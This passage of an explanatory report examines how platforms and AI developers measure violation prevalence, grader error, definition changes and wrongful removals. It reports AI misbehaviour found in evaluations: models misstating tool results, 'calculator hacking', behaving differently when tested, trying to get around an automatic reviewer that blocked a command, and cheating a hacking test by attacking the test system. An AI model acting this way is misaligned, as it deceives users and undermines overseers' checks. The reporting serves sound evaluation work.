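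The explanation is plausible. Better training lowers measured prevalence when reviewers make fewer false positives, and raises it when they recognise violations they used to miss. But if only recall changed on Instagram, the midpoints of the two ranges imply that the earlier reviewers caught at most about two thirds of the violating views. Otherwise, either reviewers had become stricter about borderline images or nudity had become more common. The two published ranges don't overlap, so anyone who treated them as the whole uncertainty would have concluded that Instagram had got worse.

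Using several reviewers doesn't solve this. If each reviewer independently wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable posts, two reviewers and a tiebreaker would together wrongly flag about 0.0003%. But reviewers learn from the same guidelines and tend to misjudge the same borderline posts, so new training can change all their answers at once. A company can have retrained reviewers relabel an old sample to measure the effect, then publish both results. Pinterest keeps its daily samples, and when prevalence rises suddenly, it relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

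### Using AI to measure prevalence

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the following report, Meta said the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It credited large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, with closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but if Meta introduced the new measuring tools over the same months, part of the fall could come from a change in how content was labeled. Readers can't separate the two causes using the published ranges.

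Pinterest's experience shows why companies want to label with language models. Dobi and colleagues found that doing so was about 15 times faster than using only people and cost less than a tenth as much, at comparable quality. Pinterest can therefore measure prevalence every day instead of every month or quarter. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the type of violation, it can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5%.

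Measured prevalence can be too low when similar models both enforce the rules and label the sample. Suppose that without enforcement, 100 of every 100,000 views would show forbidden nudity. A model detects the posts behind 60 of those views and removes them before anyone sees them. The other 40 views show drawings, which the model always misclassifies as permitted art. True prevalence is now 0.04%, but if the same model labels the sample, measured prevalence will be zero. Human reviewers with 90% recall and no false positives would measure 0.036%.

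A test on typical violations would not show how serious this problem is. The model would recognise 60% of the original violations but none of those that remain after enforcement, because enforcement has removed all the ones it can recognise. The same model could also label its own wrongful removals as correct, which would make precision look too high.

MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta would send more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still set the policies, check how well the models perform and make the riskiest decisions. This oversight is enough to protect the prevalence figure only if people also label part of the sample without seeing the model's answer.

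Pinterest uses its enforcement models to help choose the sample, but a separate language model labels it, and people check a random part of each day's sample. This is a good arrangement, but two models trained on similar data can still miss the same violations, and the human check is the main protection against that.

### Forecasting an AI model's violations before release

AI developers can label samples of production traffic in the same way, but they also want an estimate before release, when a new model has no traffic. OpenAI produces one with Deployment Simulation, the replay method behind its GPT-5.6 forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that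 reason before answering.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers had it continue conversations with GPT-5.2 from a randomly chosen user message. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the same grader labelled replies from about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
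|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. Among the forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulated deployment correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

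But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much.

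The timing also weakens the result a little. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts in April, before looking at the real outcomes. The original forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the live service, and OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

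The forecasts were also too low more often than too high. For forbidden content, 8 of the 11 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were below the actual rate, 2 were above it and 1 matched. If the harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol were too low by a factor of 1.5, the actual rate would be 12.9, so a developer could not use the forecast alone to show that the rate is below 10.

Replaying real conversations also avoids alerting an AI model that it is being tested, which may make it behave better. Platforms don't have this problem because sampling a post doesn't change it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests.

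Agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, are harder to simulate. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model also had the original session, the code and past tool responses, a detector was no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

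### What an AI grader adds to the uncertainty

An AI grader can label hundreds of thousands of conversations, far more than people could, and it applies the same instructions every time. But it has to be very accurate to measure violation rates as low as those developers report. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would add about 10 apparent violations per 100,000 responses, more than the harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers should publish the grader's false-positive rate and recall next to the prevalence figure. To measure both, they should have people label a sample of production traffic, plus extra conversations that the grader flagged.

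A shared grader can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the forecast is 5 per 100,000 and the true rate turns out to be 15, so the forecast was off by a factor of three. If the grader adds 20 false positives to both figures, they become 25 and 35, and the apparent error is only a factor of 1.4. If the grader instead misses half of all violations, both figures are halved and the forecast still appears to be off by a factor of three, although both rates are too low.

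Some violations are visible only in the model's written reasoning, for example when it states as fact something it has just noted is false. If later models write out less of their reasoning, the grader will miss more of these cases and the measured rate will fall, even if the models are no more honest.

The grader may also favour models from its own company. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used an OpenAI model to compare 15 models from four companies, and warned that the grader might be "marking its own homework". Repeating the comparison with another OpenAI model, o3, gave almost the same ranking. This makes it less likely that the ranking reflects a quirk of one grader, but both graders could still share a preference for OpenAI's models.

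### When the sample contains no violations

A developer who finds no violations in a sample can only put an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3 in n. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is about 0.003%. At that limit, a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 30,000 violating ones daily.

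The rule assumes that the grader would have recognised any violation in the sample. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. If it can't recognise a certain kind of violation, the sample gives no limit on how common that kind is.

Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to estimate, because someone has to notice them before a grader can count them. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule would give a limit of about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues set their limit for new misbehaviour nearly seven times higher, at 0.0029%, partly because they assumed they would reliably notice a new type in their audit only if it occurred at least ten times.

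### Where an average rate is the wrong measure

Most of the platforms' method works for ordinary chatbot violations, such as harassment, invented facts and sexual content, because they are common enough to show up in a sample. Developers can draw a random sample of production traffic, take extra cases from risky conversations, weight the results and publish an interval. Like the platforms, they also need to check the labels.

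The reason for counting views applies less well to chatbots. On a social network, views are a fair measure of exposure because people are harmed by what they see. But a chatbot may write a fraudulent message for one user, who then sends it to thousands of people. A rate per 100,000 responses counts that as one violation, the same as an insult that only the user reads.

For rare catastrophic misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, the average rate is the wrong measure even if the developer can estimate it, because one successful request could outweigh millions of harmless ones. A sample is also likely to miss such cases. If one occurs in every 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a one in ten chance of containing any. A developer would need to check about 30 million conversations and find no cases to conclude that the rate is below one in 10 million.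 At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day could still have 100 cases daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions take extra samples from risky conversations, which would help. But old conversations can't show what people will attempt once a more capable model makes new kinds of misuse possible. Someone planning serious harm will also search for the unusual request that works, so the model's average behaviour with ordinary users is a poor guide to whether that person will succeed. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that it complements red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming provides more useful evidence about catastrophic misuse because it can show whether a determined person can get a dangerous answer and how much effort that takes.

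## Keeping figures comparable when definitions change

Companies publish the same figures each period so that readers can see trends, but a trend is meaningful only if the company counted the same thing each time. Four kinds of change can prevent that. The company can rewrite a rule, so that a post or answer that used to be a violation no longer is. It can change the unit it counts, for example from posts to photos. It can replace the prompts it uses to test a model. It can also change which actions it counts, for example by leaving warnings out of a total that used to include them. Any of these changes can move a published figure sharply even when users post and see the same things as before.

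### Meta's log of corrections

Meta has listed its corrections by date since November 2019. The earliest entries in *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) concern a change in how Facebook counted removals. In November 2018 Facebook decided to count the removal of a post containing one photo as one piece of content, rather than as separate actions on the photo and the post. In July 2019 it discovered that its systems had not logged these actions correctly, largely because several could occur within a few milliseconds. The mistake affected content actioned, the proactive rate, appeals and restores for three quarters, from July 2018 to March 2019. Facebook published the old and corrected figures together. Prevalence didn't change, according to Radha Iyengar Plumb, who led the company's policy analysis team. That makes sense, because Facebook doesn't use its log of removals to estimate prevalence.

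Facebook could not correct all of its old figures, because a company can recalculate a figure only if it kept the underlying records. One of Facebook's systems, which dealt mainly with links, had not logged a removal if nobody tried to view the content within seven days of its creation. Facebook could not work out how many removals were missing, so it called its spam figures for the affected period a minimum.

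Most of the later corrections were small, but a few weren't. In August 2020 Meta raised one quarter's count of violent and graphic content actioned on Instagram from 2.3 million to 2.8 million. In February 2021 it revised its estimate of the prevalence of such content on Facebook from between 0.05% and 0.06% to about 0.07%, a change larger than the width of the original range.

In 2022, Meta changed what it counted as an appeal. When the pandemic reduced the number of reviewers in early 2020, Meta often let users say they disagreed with a removal without offering them a review, and it left these complaints out of its appeals figure. It later began to review many of them. From the second quarter of 2022, it counted every case it sent for another review, including these. Meta explained the new definition in the log but didn't estimate how many appeals it added, so readers can't compare the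 quarters before and after the change.

Meta did better when it changed the proactive rate in February 2023. Under the old method, an item counted as proactive if software detected it first, even if a user also reported it before Meta acted. The new method counts such an item as reactive. Meta published a table with the results of both methods for the last two quarters of 2022, so readers could see that the difference was small. Nine months later, Meta changed the rate again. It stopped treating comments as reported when users reported the post above them, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation. The log gives no comparison for that change, so readers can't reliably compare figures from before and after it.

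### The January 2025 rule change

Meta's *Getting better at measurement* (2022) acknowledges that changes to the company's policies and processes "inherently change the metrics calculations themselves". Meta made its largest such change in January 2025, when it rewrote its hate speech rules, renamed them Hateful Conduct and lifted some restrictions on what people may say about immigration and gender. At the same time, it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and said it would rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

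Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that content actioned, the proactive rate, appeals and restores fell across a range of policy areas, partly because of Meta's efforts to make fewer mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals fell by up to 50% and that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts from Facebook and Instagram that quarter. These declines have several causes. A narrower rule leaves fewer violations to remove, a higher threshold catches fewer of those that remain, and relying on user reports lowers the proactive rate almost by definition. Meta did not estimate how much each contributed.

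Meta said that prevalence was largely unchanged for most types of violation. The exceptions on Facebook were bullying and harassment, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. But where a rule has become narrower, unchanged prevalence means that content the rule still forbids has become more prevalent. If 20 in every 100,000 views broke the old rule, and five of those were views of posts that the new rule permits, prevalence should have dropped to 15. A figure of 20 would mean that views of still-forbidden content had risen by a third.

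SMEX, a digital rights organisation, warned that even small increases might hide larger ones, because relaxed enforcement detects fewer violations. That argument would work for content actioned, but it doesn't quite work for prevalence, which rises when enforcement weakens and the rule stays the same. The main problem for prevalence is a change in the rule, because the people who label the sample also apply the new rule.

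Meta handled a smaller change in definition more carefully in 2020. When it stopped classing "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech, it recalculated content actioned, the proactive rate, appeals and restores for the three previous quarters. Its account of early 2025 includes no such recalculation. Reviewers could have labelled one sample under both the old and new rules, and a single extra number would have shown how much of the hate speech category was removed by the change in definition.

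The same gap appears when Meta changes its measurements rather than its rules. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" only because it had become better at measuring it, and that actual views had not gone up. Meta needed some way of comparing the old measurements with the new ones to know this, but it didn't publish the comparison, so readers can't check the claim. They can't check its later explanations about reviewer training either.

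### OpenAI's change of test sets

AI developers often replace the test itself. By July 2025, OpenAI's recent models were passing its standard tests for forbidden content almost every time, so the tests could no longer show whether a new model was any safer. OpenAI introduced a harder set with longer conversations, called Production Benchmarks, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and warned readers to expect lower scores. OpenAI says the error rates on these difficult conversations do not represent average production traffic.

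OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent, the model it was releasing, on both sets. For requests about nonviolent crime, 100% of its answers were acceptable on the old set and 82.6% on the new one. For sexual content involving minors, the scores were 100% and 85.4%. Someone who saw only the old set's score in one document and only the new set's in the next would think the model had become far more dangerous. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again included both sets and said that OpenAI would soon drop the older one.

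Publishing both was right, but this overlap came too late to give a conversion factor. There were no failures in these categories on the old set, and zero can't be scaled up to 17.4%. The categories also differed. The old set had one score for hate, while the new one had separate scores for nonviolent hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment. A developer should introduce the harder test while the old one still produces enough failures to compare.

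The new set has changed too. OpenAI added tests on mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025. In July 2026 it merged "hate" with "harassment" and renamed "violence" as "gore". The renaming did not affect the scores, but the merger did, because a combined score depends on how many prompts come from each of the old categories. OpenAI tells readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and data all change. Instead, it reruns older models on the current test and puts the results in one table. Platforms cannot do the same, because they cannot go back and show last year's users the current feed.

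Readers comparing a new model with an older one need to know which version of the older model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the models it released that August, explains that the name GPT-5.6 Sol now covered two versions, one from July in its coding product and a newer one in ChatGPT. The card compares the newer version with three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On the gore test, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604, its May update 0.797 and its June update 0.827. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765, a large improvement on the original but a decline from both updates. OpenAI used the June update as its main comparison and reported the decline.

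A change of method can also make an earlier claim impossible to check. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content, then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the forecasts with the model's behavior after release. It could have avoided this by running the old simulation alongside the new one until it had checked the forecasts.

### Safe completions and rerouted requests

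A refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal, and a recent change in how OpenAI trains its models has made that less clear. OpenAI trained its earlier models either to help fully or to decline. With GPT-5, it began training them to give as much help as its safety policy allows, which it calls safe completion. Safe completions include partial answers, which a plain refusal rate leaves out.

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, an older model refuses 90 and gives dangerous help with 10. A newer model refuses 50, answers 46 safely in general terms and gives dangerous help with four. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 50%, but dangerous answers fall by more than half. OpenAI's main score stayed comparable after the change in training because it already counted answers that were not unsafe, whether or not the model refused. In the example, that score rises from 90% to 96%. For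 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed the score "safe completion rate" and defined it to cover the model's actions as well as its responses. This matters for a model that uses tools, because it can write a harmless message while doing something forbidden.

Anthropic changed the meaning of a refusal in another way. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests that its classifiers flagged in certain sensitive fields. Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the switch is automatic in the company's own apps, where users see a notice and the name of the model that answered. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface have to turn switching on themselves, or they get a refusal when a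 request is flagged.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself appear in developers' records under the same code, "refusal". When switching is on, that code means that every model in the chain refused. So if classifiers flag 400 of 10,000 requests and Opus 4.8 answers 380 of those, the refusal rate is 4% with switching off and 0.2% with it on, not counting requests that Fable 5 itself declines. The model, the users and the classifiers are the same in both cases. Separate counts would avoid the confusion: requests flagged, requests that another model answered, and requests that every model refused.

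The rate also depends on the unit counted. After a switch, Anthropic's apps keep the conversation on Opus until the user changes back. If only the fifth request in a 20-request conversation sets off a classifier, 5% of requests were flagged, Opus answered 80% of them (16 of 20), and the safeguards triggered in 100% of sessions. Bricken and colleagues warn that a later request that goes straight to Opus carries no marker of a switch, so developers can easily miss most of those 16 answers. They advise developers to check which model answered each request, rather than which model their software requested.

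Some interventions were at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed, after complaints from AI researchers, to show when it had flagged a request about developing advanced AI models and to switch such requests openly to Opus 4.8. A count of visible switches would have risen that week even if users' requests had stayed the same.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, to let through more harmless questions about health and education. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the date of the change and reports that, in testing, biology requests were switched to another model about 85% less often. Readers can use that figure to make a rough adjustment. If there had been 10,000 switches a week before the update, the same requests would lead to about 1,500 afterwards. A count of 1,800 would then mean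 a 20% rise in the kind of request that the new classifier flags, even though the published total had fallen by 82%. The accuracy of this adjustment depends on how closely Anthropic's tests match real use, but without it readers could not interpret the total.

### Anthropic's ban counts

Between August 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic widened the list of policies that it names as grounds for banning an account:

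| Period | Accounts banned | Policies named as grounds |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage Policy |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage Policy |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |

Anthropic (2025) named only its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses, in both February and August 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had also named its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products.

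The longer list already applied to the 1.45 million bans, so it can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million. It could explain part of the earlier rise from 690,000. If 500,000 of the 1.45 million bans were for using Claude from an unsupported country, the like-for-like increase would be 38% instead of 110%. But Anthropic may have been closing such accounts all along and only mentioned it later, in which case there was no break in the series. It may also have begun to enforce the regional policy much more strictly in 2026 without changing the page. The identical wording is therefore weak evidence that the last two counts are comparable.

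Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, so they don't help separate these explanations. Readers also can't tell from the counts how many people Anthropic banned, because one person can open hundreds of accounts. They can safely conclude only that Anthropic closed far more accounts. To say anything about misuse, they would need the number of bans under each policy and the total number of accounts.

Anthropic (2026) does break down its reports of child sexual exploitation by detection method. The unit changed there too, from pieces of content to reports, and Anthropic had added a classifier for new material to the software that recognises copies of known images. The total went from 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 to 15,079 reports in the next half-year. The classifier accounted for only 2,018 of those reports, so it doesn't explain most of the rise. Matches with known material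 accounted for 12,614, more than twice the previous total from all methods. The change of unit still prevents an exact comparison, but if one report often covers several pieces of content, the true rise was larger than it looks.

### Scoring one sample under both definitions

A company that needs to change a definition can keep its series usable in four steps:

1. Freeze the old definition. This means keeping the written rule, the instructions to reviewers, the test prompts and the exact version of any AI grader, so that someone can apply them again.
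2. Take one sample and score every item in it under both definitions.
3. Publish both results and the ratio between them.
4. Enter the change in a public log, with its date, the reason for it, and the figures and periods it affects.

For example, a platform might narrow a rule and find that 0.20% of the views in one sample break the old version and 0.14% break the new one. In the next period, 0.12% of views break the new rule. Under the new rule, prevalence has fallen by 14%, from 0.14% to 0.12%. Comparing 0.12% with the last published figure of 0.20% would show a fall of 40%, because it would include the effect of the rule change. To continue the old series, the platform can divide 0.12% by the ratio of the two sample figures (0.14 ÷ 0.20, or 0.7), which gives about 0.17%.

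The platform should apply both definitions to the same sample, because this makes the ratio between them more precise. In a sample of 100,000 views, 200 would be of posts that break the old rule, and 140 of those 200 would also break the new one. The 95% margin of error on the ratio would be about 0.06 either way. With a separate sample of that size for each rule, it would be about 0.15, because one sample might happen to contain more bad posts than the other. The 14% fall is less certain. With 100,000 views in each period, it is a fall from 140 violations to 120, which chance could easily produce. The platform would have to label about 250,000 views per period for a fall of that size to be statistically significant.

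The ratio also goes out of date. Dividing by 0.7 assumes the newly permitted posts remain the same share of what the old rule covered, but people may well post more of something once it is allowed. If these posts grew from 0.06% of views in the example to 0.10%, the rate under the old rule would be 0.22%, a rise of 10% since the change, and the estimate of 0.17% would be far too low. After a change like Meta's in 2025, a company should keep scoring a smaller sample under the old rule for at least a year.

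This is easy with an AI grader if the developer still has the old version. OpenAI made a partial adjustment of this kind in July 2025, after tightening the grader for a multilingual test. It left the older model's scores unchanged but told readers that the stricter grader would lower them by about 3% in each language.

For bans and removals, there may be nothing to sample. The company can record the policy behind each action at the time, then count the actions under both the old and new lists of policies.

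### What a change log should keep

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has one of the better change logs from an AI developer. The company published the card on September 3, 2026 and listed revisions on three dates that month. On September 22, it reported updating five of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model respects restrictions and is honest with users. It kept the original results in the main text, put the new ones in an appendix, and also ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the updated tests. One test measures how often a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has just blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. Another test gives the model a very hard hacking exercise, where it can cheat by attacking part of the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate was 55.4% on the original version and 59.6% on the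 updated one.

Some of this difference may be chance variation between runs. But OpenAI ran the smaller models it added in the appendix only on the updated tests, so the fair comparison for them is with 7.3%, a figure readers have only because OpenAI ran the older model again.

The log is less helpful elsewhere. OpenAI describes the tests as "slightly updated" without explaining what it changed. The same day, it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, the test of health answers, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. It dated and explained the correction but replaced the old scores, so anyone who hadn't saved them can't tell how large the error was or whether it had made the model look better. On September 9, it had also removed a chart comparing metrics from the section on models that think about how they will be graded, to avoid confusing readers. Facebook's 2019 correction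 is a better example because it kept the wrong figures visible next to the right ones.

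## Reporting wrongful removals, bans and refusals

Prevalence falls when a platform removes more content, even if many of the extra removals are mistakes. Reporting only prevalence therefore rewards a company for removing too much, while reporting only precision rewards it for removing too little. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break a rule, and the platform removes 800 of them along with 200 harmless posts. Its precision is 80%, because 800 of its 1,000 removals were correct. If it then acts only on the clearest cases, it might remove 300 rule-breaking posts and six harmless ones. Precision rises to 98%, but 700 rule-breaking posts stay up instead of 200.

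Meta described a case of this trade-off in August 2025, when it reported that changes it made to reduce mistakes had made violent and graphic content more prevalent on Facebook. It also said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. It didn't say how many mistakes that was, so readers couldn't tell how many wrongful removals Meta had avoided in exchange for the extra views of violent content.

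### One in ten removals, one in a thousand posts

In December 2025, Meta published its first global precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter. About one in ten removals was therefore a mistake, but Meta said it had wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

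The two ratios describe the same mistakes. If users publish 100,000 posts and the platform removes 500, 50 of them wrongly, the results are:

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that were mistakes | 50 ÷ 500 | 10%, or one in ten |
| All posts wrongly removed | 50 ÷ 100,000 | 0.05%, or one in 2,000 |

A short formula connects them:

Share of all posts wrongly removed = share of posts removed × (1 − precision)

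Meta removed less than 1% of the content on its platforms, so the share of all content wrongly removed would have been below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake. The counts give a better sense of scale. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reported more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook that quarter and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, together over 570,000 a day. Meta said only that users had produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content. If the total was 200 billion, about four in ten removals would have had to be mistakes for wrongful removals to reach one in 1,000 pieces of content.

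Like prevalence, the share of all posts wrongly removed improves when users produce more harmless content. A small risk per post also adds up. At 0.05%, someone who posts 1,000 times a year would have a 39% chance of losing at least one post wrongly if mistakes were random. They probably aren't, since someone who photographs nudes or writes about terrorism is more likely to set off a filter than someone who posts recipes. Precision and the number of mistakes are more useful, and a company that reports the share of all posts should report them alongside it.

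Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* presents precision as an aggregate across policies, which can hide poor performance under one rule. If 90% of removals were spam, with a precision of 94%, and the rest had a precision of 64%, the overall figure would still be 91%. Meta says the measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions, and Meta's own reviewers decide which were correct. Its explanation of the measure also gets an example backwards, describing a precision of 98% to 99% as 9,800 to 9,900 items in 10,000 "incorrectly identified as violating".

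A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta said a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". If the number had exactly doubled for one week, precision that week would have dropped from 90% to about 82%, but total false positives for the quarter would have risen by only 8%.

### Why Meta began publishing precision in 2025

Meta published its first precision figures eleven months after it decided to allow more speech. They were unflattering, showing one mistake in ten removals, but they filled a real gap. None of Meta's five established figures estimated how many removals were wrong. Restores came closest, but they count only the mistakes that a user or the company noticed. Outside groups had been asking for the accuracy of automated moderation for years, and wrongful decisions were common across the industry. The European Commission's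 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the companies' own systems.

But the order of events suggests that the policy change prompted the measure. Meta announced in January 2025 that it wanted fewer mistakes, reported that spring that it had halved them in the US, and introduced a global measure only after making the changes. The trade publication Social Media Today sarcastically called it "completely coincidental" that Meta's new approach matched President Trump's preferences. Meta's announcement gave no precision figure for 2024, so the series can't show whether enforcement became more accurate after January 2025.

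The reported fall in US mistakes doesn't show that precision improved, because a company that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 200 mistakes to 250 removals with 50 mistakes, it has cut mistakes by 75%, but its precision is still 80%. Meta cut removals sharply in early 2025, but by a smaller percentage than the reported fall in mistakes, so some real improvement in precision is likely.

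The policy change better explains the timing, but it doesn't justify dropping the measure, which platforms should have published from the start. If Meta kept a sample of its 2024 removals, reviewers could still label them under the rules that applied then and supply the missing baseline.

### Appeals at Anthropic

The appeals and overturned bans that Anthropic reports both rose steeply in the first half of 2026:

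| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold, much more than the number of bans. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, so a higher appeal rate doesn't explain the difference. A larger share of Anthropic's bans may have been wrong, perhaps because of one faulty detection method that it later corrected. Anthropic may also have become more generous in deciding appeals. The figures are a reason to ask Anthropic which happened.

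Neither percentage is an error rate. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they differ from those who didn't. A spammer with hundreds of accounts can open another one instead of appealing, while a paying customer who has lost months of work has a strong reason to object. Reviewers can also wrongly reject an appeal.

The 0.37% has the opposite problem, because it counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. If 1% of those 11 million bans were mistakes, there would be another 110,000 wrongful bans, and the true error rate would be about 1.3%. If 10.6% of them were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The 0.37% is also only an approximate minimum, because some of the overturned bans may date from the previous period.

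Anthropic could estimate the error rate the way Meta estimates precision, by drawing a random sample of all bans and having new reviewers examine them. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would measure that rate to within about one percentage point.

### Disputes that reach Appeals Centre Europe

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, though platforms don't have to follow its decisions. It is independent of the platforms, but according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded.

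Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases:

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left reported content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

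These percentages cover only disputed decisions, so they can exceed 50% even when a platform gets nearly all of its decisions right. For example, a platform that removes a million posts with 99% precision wrongly removes 10,000 of them. If 300 of the people it wronged file a dispute, along with 280 people whose posts it rightly removed, the overturn rate will be 52%.

Campaign groups also shape the results. Three organisations that monitor hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of which concerned hate speech in Slovak. Because these groups look for posts that break the rules, their cases are useful examples of what moderation misses but a poor basis for estimating how often it misses things.

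The platforms have an even larger influence, because the centre can review only the content they send it. In 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72%, a platform didn't provide the content and the centre decided for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe rightly leaves these decisions out of its overall rate of 59%. If it had reviewed them all, the rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%. The problem is worst for suspensions, where Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. If platforms tend to send the cases they expect to win, the 35% is too low.

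Default decisions have a similar effect at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. It found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified across all concluded proceedings, but 72.1% where it reviewed the substance of the case, Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Several of the writers work for User Rights, and they present the high rates as a sign of the system's value. The gap between 72.1% and the 59% at Appeals Centre Europe could come from different cases, platforms or standards.

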